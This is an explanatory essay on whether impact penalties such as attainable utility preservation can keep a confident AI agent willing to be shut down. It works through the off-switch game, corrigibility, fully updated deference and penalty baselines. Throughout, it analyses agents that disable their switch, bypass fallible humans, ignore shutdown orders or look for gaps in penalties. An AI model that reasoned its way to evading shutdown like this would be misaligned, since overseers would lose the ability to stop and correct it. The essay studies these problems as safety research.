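# Whether impact penalties can keep an AI agent open to shutdown once it is certain what humans want

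## The off switch, the impact penalty and the question

An off switch lets people stop a machine that is doing something they did not intend. This is harder with an AI agent, a program that picks its actions to score as highly as possible on some objective, than with most machines. The agent generally scores nothing more once it is off, or, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Staying on therefore helps with almost any objective the agent might have, so a capable enough agent has a reason to keep people away from the switch even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

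Two lines of work in alignment theory, the study of how to get AI agents to do what people intend, address whether an agent will accept shutdown. In the off-switch game, the agent is unsure what the human wants, so it learns something useful when the human decides to press the switch. It has less reason to defer as it grows more confident about what the human wants. Impact penalties lower the agent's score when an action greatly changes what it could go on to achieve, as escaping shutdown does. Such a penalty might give a confident agent enough reason to accept shutdown, or it might only lower the score for escaping without preventing it.

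### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a game between a human and a robot. The robot has some action in view, worth an amount U to the human, and U may be positive or negative. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, leaving the human no chance to stop it (disabling the switch is one way to do this);
- propose the action and wait, after which the human either presses the switch or lets the robot go ahead;
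- switch itself off.

A robot that is off does nothing, for good or ill, and the authors score that as 0. The payoffs are then as follows.

| Robot's move | Human would press the switch | Human would let the robot go on |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players want the same number to be high, since the robot's goal is to do well by the human. The human has at least a rough idea of U, while the robot has only a range of guesses, whose spread is its reward uncertainty. Deference means waiting for the human's decision and accepting it, and bypass means acting without giving her a chance to stop the action.

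Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses an example from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with all values equally likely. The average is 10, so booking without asking is better than doing nothing. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice values the hotel at zero or more and approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. There is a 40% chance that she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. The gain of 8 over booking without asking comes entirely from the 40% of cases in which Alice refuses, where the booking would have been worth −20 to her on average.

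Asking beats booking only because Alice's answer depends on what she wants. If she answered by tossing a coin, asking would be worth half of 10, and Rob would do better to book at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this dependence crucial because it distinguishes a person switching the robot off from a lightning strike doing so. The advantage of asking also depends on how unsure Rob is. If his guesses run from −10 to 90, he is 90% sure Alice wants the hotel, and booking is worth 40 while asking is worth 40.5.

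The game is deliberately simple, with one action and one decision. "The Off-Switch Game" compares it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, as a toy model of messier situations with many humans, many machines, deception and physical force. The paper leaves several complications for later, including a penalty to the robot for disabling its switch. An impact penalty is a natural candidate, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell went on to co-write one of the papers that propose impact penalties.

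### What accepting shutdown requires

What people want from an off switch is easy to underspecify. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists outside correction. Such an agent does not deceive its programmers, repairs its safety measures when they break (or at least reports the damage), and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other agents. For a shutdown button, they set out five demands. The agent's objective must make it shut down when someone presses the button, and must give it no incentive either to prevent the press or to cause it. Any agents it builds must also obey shutdown commands, and when nobody has pressed the button, it should carry out its normal task.

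The ban on causing a press is needed because a designer might set the reward for shutdown too high. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent will give up something else it values to prevent a press if that reward is too low, and to cause a press if it is too high. If the reward is too high and the agent cannot reach its own button, it might do harm on purpose so that somebody would press it. None of the designs they examined met all five demands.

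Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, uses a narrower version. In some specified set of circumstances, the agent should shut down on request and should not try to prevent such requests. In all other circumstances, it should pursue its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing requests, reasoning that an agent whose actions are heading for catastrophe may do well to encourage people to stop it. He also argues that the standard arguments for the difficulty of shutting down a catastrophically dangerous agent all need further assumptions and evidence, but his definition is useful whether or not one shares that view.

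The reference to circumstances matters because obeying the switch is not always desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger an off switch. The concern here is with cases where a competent person with the authority to stop the agent wants to do so.

Accepting shutdown means both complying with a request and not preventing one. The off-switch game tests only whether the robot prevents a request, so its results should not be taken as results about compliance. The robot decides only whether to give the human the chance to press the switch. Once it has chosen to wait, it has no further move, and the switch works by the rules of the game. In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent acts again after the button press and could in principle ignore it.

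### States, actions and Q-values

Impact penalties come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. An *action* takes the agent from one state to the next, sometimes with an element of chance. The *no-op* is the action of doing nothing. The *reward* is the number the agent receives for taking a given action in a given state. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so an agent with γ near 1 gives substantial weight to rewards far in the future.

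The *Q-value* of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can get if it takes that action now and acts optimally from then on. It equals the reward for the action plus γ times the highest Q-value available in the next state.

Suppose a robot carrying a parcel needs two moves to get through a door, and earns 10 points for the second. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. The first move earns nothing but leaves the robot one move from the 10 points, so its Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting a turn before walking is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

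Now add a supervisor who will switch the robot off at the end of this turn unless the robot spends the turn disabling the switch. Doing nothing and stepping forward both have a Q-value of 0, because the robot is switched off before it reaches the door. Disabling the switch has a Q-value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, because the robot is still running and two moves from the door. An agent that maximises this reward therefore disables the switch, gaining 8.1. With γ at 0.5 it would gain only 2.5, because a short-sighted agent has less to lose from shutdown.

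This calculation does not include the supervisor's reasons. The robot takes its reward as given and treats the approaching hand only as an obstacle to earning 10 points. In the hotel example, by contrast, Rob treats Alice's refusal as evidence that booking was a bad idea.

### What an impact penalty is

The designer subtracts an impact penalty from the agent's reward in proportion to how much an action changes what the agent could achieve afterwards, compared with a baseline, usually doing nothing. A number called the penalty weight (λ) sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of change. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduce attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures the change with auxiliary rewards, extra reward functions that the agent does not pursue. An action has a large impact if it changes their Q-values a lot. The original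 aim was to prevent accidents. A factory robot with a badly written reward might break a vase or spill paint, and such damage interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers should have written down. AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses because of shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the robot being switched off, a robot that hides in the factory ends up able to achieve more than the baseline, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method from Q-values to other scoring functions and adjusts the penalty weight as the system runs.

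### The agent that is confident and wrong

A second reason for deference would be useful mainly when an agent is sure what people want but mistaken. An agent that is unsure already has a reason to ask, at least if it trusts their answers, and one that is sure and right may do no harm by going ahead.

Even an agent that fully knows the human's preferences may need an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in a footnote that the human may know some fact about the world that the robot lacks, and may see that a course of action is disastrous when the robot does not. In the hotel example, suppose Rob is certain that the booking is worth 50 to Alice, and it would be if her meeting hadn't moved to another city. The move makes the booking worth −40, so a veto would save Alice 40 points. Rob sees no benefit in giving her the chance to veto, because Rob expects her to approve and the result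 to be worth 50 either way. If Rob suspects that Alice might refuse by mistake, asking looks worse than booking.

Making the agent permanently doubtful can make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Doubt beyond that point strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

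An agent can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The agent may be quite unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and willing to learn. But it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it does not consider that satisfaction might be the wrong target.

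Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, designs an agent that accepts correction, but he warns against relying on that alone, because people find out about a loophole in an agent's objective when the agent uses it, and they might not survive. He therefore calls for "a layered approach". *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) takes this principle from the safety engineering of physical systems, where designers combine protections that fail for different reasons. Two safeguards that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if the same faults disable both.

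An impact penalty is arguably a layer of this sort. The agent computes it from auxiliary rewards, not from its beliefs about what Alice wants, so the penalty can still work when those beliefs are wrong. Other designs use related quantities to set a limit instead of a penalty. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes several safety interlocks for a single agent, including a manual stop button and an automatic stop that triggers when a measure of the agent's ability to achieve goals exceeds a fixed maximum.

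Holtman and Soares and colleagues also give reasons to doubt penalties. Holtman would penalize the agent for any object that enters a "safety zone" around its core hardware, but only in addition to physical protection, because the agent may find loopholes in the definition of the zone. He also considers penalties for manipulating people, but says an agent with unlimited reward at stake will be strongly motivated to find gaps in them. He instead chooses a method that compensates the agent for changes to its objective. Soares and colleagues compare adding penalty terms to fitting a cooling element in a toaster that burns the bread. The agent still has its original reason to resist, and now also has a reason to search for forms of resistance that the penalty doesn't cover. They would prefer an agent that never had the incentive to resist. Their objection is strong when a penalty is the only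 protection and weaker when it backs up others, though even a backup has to work against an agent that is trying to get around it.

### Two rival answers

An impact penalty might give an agent a reason to accept shutdown even when it is certain what humans want. In the off-switch game, the agent defers to humans because it is uncertain what they want, so it loses that reason once it becomes certain. The penalty would still apply, because escaping shutdown changes what the agent can achieve regardless of what it believes about human wishes.

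The rival answer is that a confident agent will still disable the switch if it expects to gain more than the penalty takes away. In the parcel example, the robot gained 8.1 by disabling the switch, so a penalty of 10 would stop it. If the parcel were worth 100 instead of 10, the robot would gain 81 by disabling the switch, or 71 after the penalty, and would go ahead even though its beliefs about the supervisor were the same. If this answer is right, a designer relying on the penalty has to know how much the agent expects to gain and set λ accordingly before the agent encounters the switch.

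## How deference fades as the agent becomes confident

The case for an impact penalty depends on how much reason of its own the agent still has to defer once it is confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure that reason by Δ, the value of proposing the action and waiting for the human minus the value of the best thing the agent could do without asking. If Δ is positive, the agent waits. If Δ is negative, the agent acts without asking when it thinks the action is good on average, and switches itself off when it thinks the action is bad on average.

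### The incentive to wait

The robot does not know U, the worth of its action to the human, but it has beliefs about U, and E[U] is the average over those beliefs. Let π(U) be the chance that the human lets the action go ahead when it is worth U. With the game's payoffs, waiting is worth E[π(U)U] on average, and the best alternative is worth the larger of E[U] (acting at once) and 0 (switching off). Hence

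Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

When E[U] is positive, the robot's alternative to deferring is to act at once, and the formula becomes Δ = −E[(1 − π(U))U], where 1 − π(U) is the chance that the human presses the switch. Pressing it prevents harm when U is negative and blocks something good when U is positive, so Δ is the harm the robot expects the switch to prevent minus the good it expects the switch to block.

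Theorem 1 of "The Off-Switch Game" covers a faultless human, who presses the switch exactly when U is negative. She never blocks anything good, so Δ cannot be negative. Δ is positive if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. In the hotel example, Δ is the 8 points Rob gained by asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the theorem holds however confident the robot is. But it guarantees only the sign of Δ. When Rob was 90% sure that Alice wanted the hotel, the gain from asking was 0.1 × 5, or half a point.

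### A certain robot and a fallible human

Corollary 1 deals with a robot that is certain of U. Waiting is then optimal if and only if the human is rational, meaning that she always makes the right choice about the switch. This follows directly from the definition of Δ. If the robot is certain that U equals some number u, there is nothing to average over, and Δ = π(u)u − max(u, 0). For a positive u this is −u(1 − π(u)), and for a negative u it is uπ(u). Neither can be above zero, and each equals zero only if the human is sure to choose correctly. (The two cases appear to be swapped in the paper's printed formula. As printed, Δ would never be negative whatever the human did, and the corollary would not follow.)

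"Optimal" here means only that nothing else is better. If the robot is certain what the human wants and the human never makes mistakes, waiting and acting at once lead to the same result, so the robot has no preference between them. Any chance of a mistaken veto makes it prefer to bypass the human. If Rob is certain that the booking is worth 50 to Alice and thinks she would wrongly refuse one time in a hundred, asking her lowers the expected value by half a point. When the two options are exactly tied, a tiny penalty for bypassing the human would make the robot prefer to wait.

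Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not find the corollary surprising, because if a robot knows what the human wants and expects her to choose badly, it serves her better by preventing that choice. But a robot with a false belief about U reasons the same way.

### A worked example

Between uncertainty and certainty, Δ can fall very fast. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 1, so that it expects the action to do some good. The standard deviation, σ, measures its reward uncertainty. Let L be the harm that a faultless human would prevent on average. For this belief,

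L = σφ(1/σ) − Φ(−1/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point. With a faultless human, Δ = L.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, regardless of the stakes. Her vetoes then prevent only (1 − e)L of harm. They also block e(1 + L) of good, because the good outcomes contribute 1 + L to the average. The harm prevented minus the good blocked is Δ = (1 − 2e)L − e.

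| Standard deviation of the belief | Chance that the action is harmful | Δ, faultless human | Δ, 5% error rate | Error rate at which Δ reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | +0.025 | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | −0.046 | 0.42% |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 | −0.050 | 0.0002% |

Halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 cuts the incentive to wait for a human who never makes mistakes by a factor of about 20, and halving it again cuts it by a factor of more than 2,000. At a standard deviation of 0.25, the robot would rather bypass a human who makes two mistakes in a million than wait for her. The expected loss from her mistakes barely changes as the standard deviation shrinks. At a 5% error rate, it stays close to 0.05 because the robot still expects the action to be worth about 1 and to lose that value one time in twenty.

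Part of this collapse comes from the shape of the bell curve, which makes outcomes far from the mean extremely rare. A robot might instead be 99% sure that its action is worth about 2, but see a 1% chance that it is worth −100. The mean is again about 1. A faultless human would prevent an average harm of 1, so Δ is 1, and it is still about 0.85 if the human errs 5% of the time. This robot is confident in the everyday sense, but it has a strong incentive to ask because its beliefs are widely spread. The incentive disappears only when the robot gives almost no weight to serious harm.

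### Which mistakes the human makes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, whereas a fixed error rate makes mistakes equally likely whatever the stakes. In their model, the human lets the action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's utility to her. When β is close to 0, she almost never makes a mistake, and when it is very large, her decision is close to a coin toss.

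For a Gaussian belief with mean μ they then prove that

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C),

where C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ is the slope of π, or how much readier she is to allow the action when it is worth slightly more. The second term is what the robot would lose if overrulings came at random, like lightning. The first is the value of her decision as information, and it is proportional to the variance of the robot's beliefs. As the robot becomes certain, the first term vanishes and the second in general does not.

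Under both assumptions about error, a robot that is certain what humans want should bypass a fallible human, but the size of the gain differs. With a fixed error rate e, the gain is eu, which grows in proportion to the stakes u. If the error rate instead falls as the stakes rise, the gain is u/(1 + exp(u/β)), which never exceeds about 0.28β and shrinks towards zero when the stakes are high. For an action worth 100, the robot gains 5 points from bypass with a fixed error rate of 5%, but less than 0.005 under the second assumption with β = 10. The gain from bypass is therefore much easier to outweigh if people make fewer mistakes about important things and the robot believes that they do.

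Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both the bell curve and the formula for human error. They show that five numbers determine what the robot does, whatever the shape of its beliefs:

- the probability that the action is good;
- its average worth if it is good;
- its average worth if it is bad;
- the chance that the human chooses correctly when it is good;
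- the chance that she chooses correctly when it is bad.

The robot prefers acting at once to waiting when it expects to lose more from mistaken vetoes than it gains from correct ones. As it becomes more confident that the action is good, the harm it expects correct vetoes to prevent shrinks towards zero, while the good it expects mistaken vetoes to block stays roughly the same.

Wängberg and colleagues model an unreliable human as a rational player who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for her. In those cases she and the robot are formally opponents, even though the robot's only purpose is to serve her.

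Neth applies this to the Rob who is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε. Mistaken refusals lower the expected payoff by 0.9 × ε × 45, and correct ones raise it by 0.1 × (1 − ε) × 5. The two are equal when ε is about 1.2%, and above that Rob books without asking. The error could come from a noisy channel, but Neth also mentions lying and self-deception, which are harder to fix. For any error rate above zero, Rob would also book without asking if he were confident enough.

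### Listening and deferring

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their first theorem to a standard result that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good showed that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by learning something before it decides, provided that getting the information does not itself lower its utility. This might suggest that Rob should always want to hear from Alice, whatever her error rate.

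Neth replies that deferring requires more than learning, because Rob must also give up the right to overrule Alice. If her answers are misleading 2% of the time, booking at once is worth 40 and deferring is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer while remaining free to ignore it is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book no matter what she said. An agent could therefore consult people faithfully and still not accept shutdown.

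Neth also doubts that an agent would always value learning. Good's proof assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard probabilistic rule for updating on evidence. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, and a sensible agent may suspect that its own updating will sometimes go wrong. Such an agent can rationally turn down free information. Some decision theories that give extra weight to bad outcomes also allow an agent to turn it down, because evidence can mislead. These doubts apply to uncertain agents as well as confident ones, so they weaken the uncertainty-based reason to defer even before it fades. The misleading signal is a more serious problem for a confident agent, because it arises even under standard decision theory.

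### When the agent knows what the human knows

In the off-switch game, the human knows something the robot doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see only part of the situation. In its main example, an AI assistant has code that would delete some files for its user. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code works with. All four combinations are equally likely.

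| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by approving when she has the new version and refusing when she has the old one, which is worth 1 on average. The pair averages 1.75 if the assistant instead runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. This is the best the two can do together, and it means the assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user who shares its goal.

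Garber and colleagues also prove that if the human knows everything the AI knows, the two can do as well as possible with the AI always waiting, and that if the AI knows everything the human knows, they can do as well as possible with it never waiting. Neither side has to know the whole truth for this to hold. The AI also has no need to wait if the human can tell it everything she has observed. Perfect communication from people to the AI therefore removes the reason for deference that depends on people knowing something the AI doesn't, even though such communication sounds like a safety measure.

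Giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often. Garber and colleagues construct cases of each. In a variant of the file example, the assistant always asks when the user knows only roughly which version she has. Once she knows the exact version, it asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking, and their average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Part of the reason is that the user can now infer from a request which type of code she is being asked about. The result concerns what is best for the pair in a single round, assuming that asking does not lower the payoff and that the human is rational. It shows that informing people cannot be relied on to make an AI more willing to defer, but not that it generally makes an AI less willing.

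### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of further information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide whether to act.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, made this into a general objection, which Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out. In one example, an AI considers three descriptions of what people value and thinks each equally likely to be right. It starts acting on one of them and sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that this description was wrong and that one of the other two is right, with even odds. A compromise between those two would score 5 by the correct description, while the programmers, who know which one is correct, would score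 7 if left to themselves. Shutting down is then better than carrying on, even if the AI is far more capable than they are.

But the AI can also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which description is correct, and then act on it. If that would score 10, it beats shutting down. The AI's uncertainty gives it a reason to learn from people, and in this case it learns more by staying on. Once it has learned everything it can, it has "fully updated" and has nothing more to gain by deferring.

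Shutdown is the worse option in this example because it wastes the AI's abilities. The original game leaves this out. Its robot considers only one action, and if the human is faultless, the robot gets exactly the same result whether it waits for her or learns U independently and then decides. An AI gains from evading the switch when it has many possible actions and could do more with its knowledge than people could do without the AI.

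Yudkowsky argues that the problem also affects the AI long before it has finished learning. If it can predict that it will eventually want to act without interference, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now. It is hard to prevent this by making the AI believe that observation cannot settle what people value. The AI defers only because it thinks that people's behaviour reflects the right values, which makes that behaviour evidence about them. If the AI's doubt had no connection to human behaviour, people's decisions would give it no reason to defer, and it would act on the average of the possibilities as if that were a fixed goal.

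The Arbital article largely grants that an AI which has correctly learned what people want does not need to defer. If designers could specify a starting point from which the AI would reliably learn the right values, they could let it learn and trust the result. Losing deference is a problem when the AI would end up with values that differ from people's, which is also when people would most want the shutdown switch to work. Yudkowsky thinks this outcome likely for any starting point that anyone knew how to write down in 2017. How serious the problem is therefore depends largely on whether the AI's learning can go wrong in a way that more evidence would not correct. It also depends on how well the AI can foresee its own conclusions, since an AI that cannot foresee them will keep deferring for a while, and its designers may notice the error in that time.

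Yudkowsky suggests researching an AI that expects its conclusions about human values to be wrong even after it has considered all the evidence, including the evidence that people want to shut it down. He does not know how to build one. An AI that reasons in the ordinary way updates on that evidence and then trusts its new conclusion.

### Three routes to confidence

An agent can be certain about what people want because it learned correctly, started from a wrong prior (its beliefs before it has any evidence), or is overconfident. Δ depends on the agent's beliefs, whether or not they are true, so three agents that reached the same belief by these different routes would treat the switch the same way, even though they are not equally dangerous.

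An agent that has correctly learned what humans want bypasses them mainly where they would have made a mistake, and its actions may well serve them better than obedience would. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a disagreement over whether it is a feature or a bug that an agent treats shutdown as evidence about reward. The case for calling it a feature is strong when the agent has learned correctly. But people usually cannot tell whether it has, and the off switch is most useful to them when they cannot tell.

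*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) points out that an agent certain of its goal may still value oversight that catches its errors. Rob might be certain that Alice wants the hotel and yet know that it sometimes books the wrong dates. In the off-switch game this counts as uncertainty about U, because a booking for the wrong dates is worth less to her. Clark calls an agent "settled" if it sees no corrective value in oversight, either as information about its goal or as a check on its mistakes. A settled agent treats human intervention as pure interference. Its expected loss from oversight is vL, where v is the probability that people use their veto and L is the loss to its goal if they do. This loss is separate from any penalty for evading oversight.

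Clark restates the conditions for deference in an agent that is not settled: its uncertainty must be well calibrated, people's decisions must be a good enough guide to what they want, and the agent must not be able to get the same information elsewhere. Having its errors caught also becomes less valuable as the agent becomes more competent. Clark conjectures that settled agents are the default, because current training methods optimise behaviour against fixed stand-ins for what people want and do not build in doubt about the goal. But Clark admits that these methods also rely on people catching errors, and that there is not yet a basis for choosing between this conjecture and Paul Christiano's view that training can make openness to correction stable.

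An agent can only use evidence to decide among the possibilities it considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that when the truth is not among them, the agent can ignore an order to shut down. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a human reward that it has to infer. In Carey's example, an agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on a fact that only the human knows. In one case in ten, a programming error flips a sign, and the agent believes that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. The agent is still uncertain about the fact and assigns it the correct probabilities, but it prefers the risky option either way, so nothing the human tells it, including an order to shut down, can change its choice. The −50 outcome happens 5%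 of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human could hope to gain from the whole arrangement. Carey notes that a wrong prior would produce the same behaviour with a trivial change to the example.

Uncertainty about the reward is therefore not enough to make an agent defer. This agent is quite uncertain, but every reward it considers possible favors the same choice. More observation would not help, because its beliefs would not converge on the truth.

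Carey also tries building the agent so that it must obey shutdown orders. This works while the agent has to pass through a state in which the button functions, and gives the human a strategy worth 0.9. If the faulty agent can bypass that state, it does. Compensating the agent for the reward it loses through shutdown makes the outcome depend on small differences. In Carey's version, the agent accepts the button if avoiding it is slightly worse for the agent, and avoids it if doing so is slightly better, for example because it can use the button's hardware for something else.

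An overconfident agent may consider all the right possibilities and still draw too strong a conclusion from its evidence. In the Gaussian example, suppose the evidence supports a standard deviation of 1, but the agent's is 0.25, and people make the wrong choice 5% of the time. The agent calculates that waiting would lose 0.050, so it bypasses them. Under the beliefs that the evidence supports, waiting would have gained 0.025. The agent cannot discover its overconfidence by recalculating Δ, because the calculation starts from the overconfident belief. Better calibration would fix this agent, whereas an agent whose prior excludes the truth needs a different prior.

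## How an impact penalty charges an agent for escaping shutdown

An agent that is confident about what humans want, however it became so, needs a reason other than uncertainty to accept shutdown. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) gives it one by penalizing escape. The size of the penalty depends on the baseline and on how the designer measures what the agent could achieve.

### From auxiliary rewards to a penalty

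The designer first supplies a set of auxiliary rewards. These don't have to resemble the task or include the reward the designer should have written down. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues generated each auxiliary reward by giving every state a random value between 0 and 1. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the Q-value of action a in state s for the auxiliary reward Rᵢ.

AUP compares each Q-value with the one for the no-op, written ∅, and adds up the differences without regard to sign:

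PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. AUP therefore divides it by the total the agent could attain after doing nothing for a turn:

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Doubling every auxiliary reward doubles both sums and leaves the ratio as it was. (A designer can also divide by the penalty for some mild action.) The agent then maximises

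R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where R is the task reward and λ the penalty weight. Turner and colleagues read λ loosely as the designer's estimate of how badly R may be specified. How to choose it for tasks of different sizes is a separate problem.

In this example, the parcel robot has two auxiliary rewards, A and B, and γ is again 0.9. At the robot's current position, A gives 0.8 per step and B gives 0.4, and neither gives more anywhere else. If the robot keeps running, it can attain 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8 from A and 4 from B. If somebody switches it off at the end of this turn, it gets only 0.8 from A and 0.4 from B. The table shows the penalties for three actions when λ is 0.67.

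| Action | A and B after the action | A and B after doing nothing | PENALTY | SCALE | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes damage that cuts B to 0.1 a step | 8 and 1.3 | 8 and 4 | 2.7 | 12 | 0.15 |
| Switches itself off, with no shutdown coming | 0.8 and 0.4 | 8 and 4 | 10.8 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Disables the switch, with shutdown coming | 8 and 4 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 10.8 | 1.2 | 6.0 |

AUP penalizes disabling the switch heavily because the robot would have been able to do almost nothing if it had taken no action. If the parcel is worth 1 point, escaping gains the robot 0.81 points, but AUP subtracts 6.0. This deduction is ten times as large as the one for switching itself off, although PENALTY is the same, because SCALE shrinks when shutdown is close. AUP subtracts nothing if the robot waits for the supervisor, since it then compares the no-op with itself.

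AUP first appeared in a 2018 essay, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. In that version, the designer chooses a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, and an impact budget N. AUP then scales the penalty for each action by dividing it by N times the impact of making the paperclip. The essay proves that the agent leaves its off-switch alone whenever the scaled penalty for disabling it exceeds the extra utility the agent expects from staying on. Task utility runs from 0 to 1, so a scaled penalty above 1 always suffices. In one example, an agent is certain that a human will turn it off, and it can reach the square that earns it utility only by disabling the switch. The penalty is above the threshold, so the agent lets the shutdown happen.

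### Why gains count as well as losses

Penalising an agent for becoming more capable may seem odd, and Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, propose a measure that doesn't. They score how easily an agent can get from one state to another. The score is 1 if the agent is already there, falls with each step needed, and is 0 if no route exists. Relative reachability is the average drop in this score, over all possible destinations, compared with the baseline. An agent is penalised for breaking a vase, because it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact, but not for opening a door, which lets it reach more states.

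This works well for preventing accidents. In a gridworld where a box blocks the way to the goal, the measure steers the agent away from pushing the box into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it. But escaping shutdown makes nothing harder to reach, so a rule that counted only losses would give the parcel robot a penalty of 0 for disabling the switch and still penalize it 0.60 for switching itself off. "Towards a New Impact Measure" warns that relative reachability might even strengthen an agent's incentive to survive, since an agent that is off can no longer reach any of the states it could reach before.

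For shutdown, it matters whether an impact penalty counts all changes or only decreases, not whether it uses relative reachability or AUP. Krakovna and colleagues show that both measures add up differences in some kind of value between the actual state and a baseline, and that a designer can build either one to count all changes or only decreases. They tried these combinations in an off-switch gridworld, using agents that learned by trial and error. When the baseline was what would have happened had the agent never acted, agents penalized only for decreases disabled the switch under both measures, while agents penalized for all changes left it alone.

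Counting all changes also discourages the agent from switching itself off, which matters because Soares and colleagues ask for an agent with no incentive to cause shutdown. Suppose the parcel robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the supervisor will switch it off this turn. If it does nothing, it has a 10% chance of carrying on. Disabling the switch would raise that chance and switching itself off would remove it, so both actions are penalised, by 2.9 and 0.3 points respectively. "Towards a New Impact Measure" predicts that an AUP agent would take care not to alter the likelihood of shutdown in either direction. Such an agent would also avoid provoking somebody into pressing the button, provided that its model of people was good enough to predict their reaction.

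### What the agent's action is compared with

Every impact penalty needs a baseline, and researchers have mainly considered three.

The *starting-state* baseline is the situation in which the agent began. It counts every later change as a departure, even the movement of a clock's hands, so it encourages an agent to prevent things that would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this with a conveyor belt that carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer. Once somebody eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so agents with this baseline took the plate off the belt. Shutting down an agent that was running at the start is also a large departure from that state, so one would expect this baseline to favour escape.

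The *inaction* baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. It doesn't encourage the agent to interfere with the sushi, because the customer eats it either way. But it can cause a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the penalty continues for as long as the vase is intact. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to end the penalty.

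The *stepwise inaction* baseline, which AUP uses, is what would happen if the agent did nothing from the current step onward. An action incurs its penalty once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the action later.

The choice between the last two baselines also affects shutdown, which the vase example doesn't show. People usually switch a machine off because of something it has done. Suppose a factory robot paints vases the wrong colour and a worker walks over to switch it off. If the robot had never acted, there would be no badly painted vases, the worker would have stayed where she was, and the robot would still be on. Being off is therefore a departure from the inaction baseline, and escaping the worker keeps the robot close to it. The penalty then discourages shutdown in exactly the cases where people have most reason to want it. The stepwise baseline starts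 from the current situation, with the worker already on her way. Doing nothing now leads to shutdown, so escaping is the departure that gets penalised.

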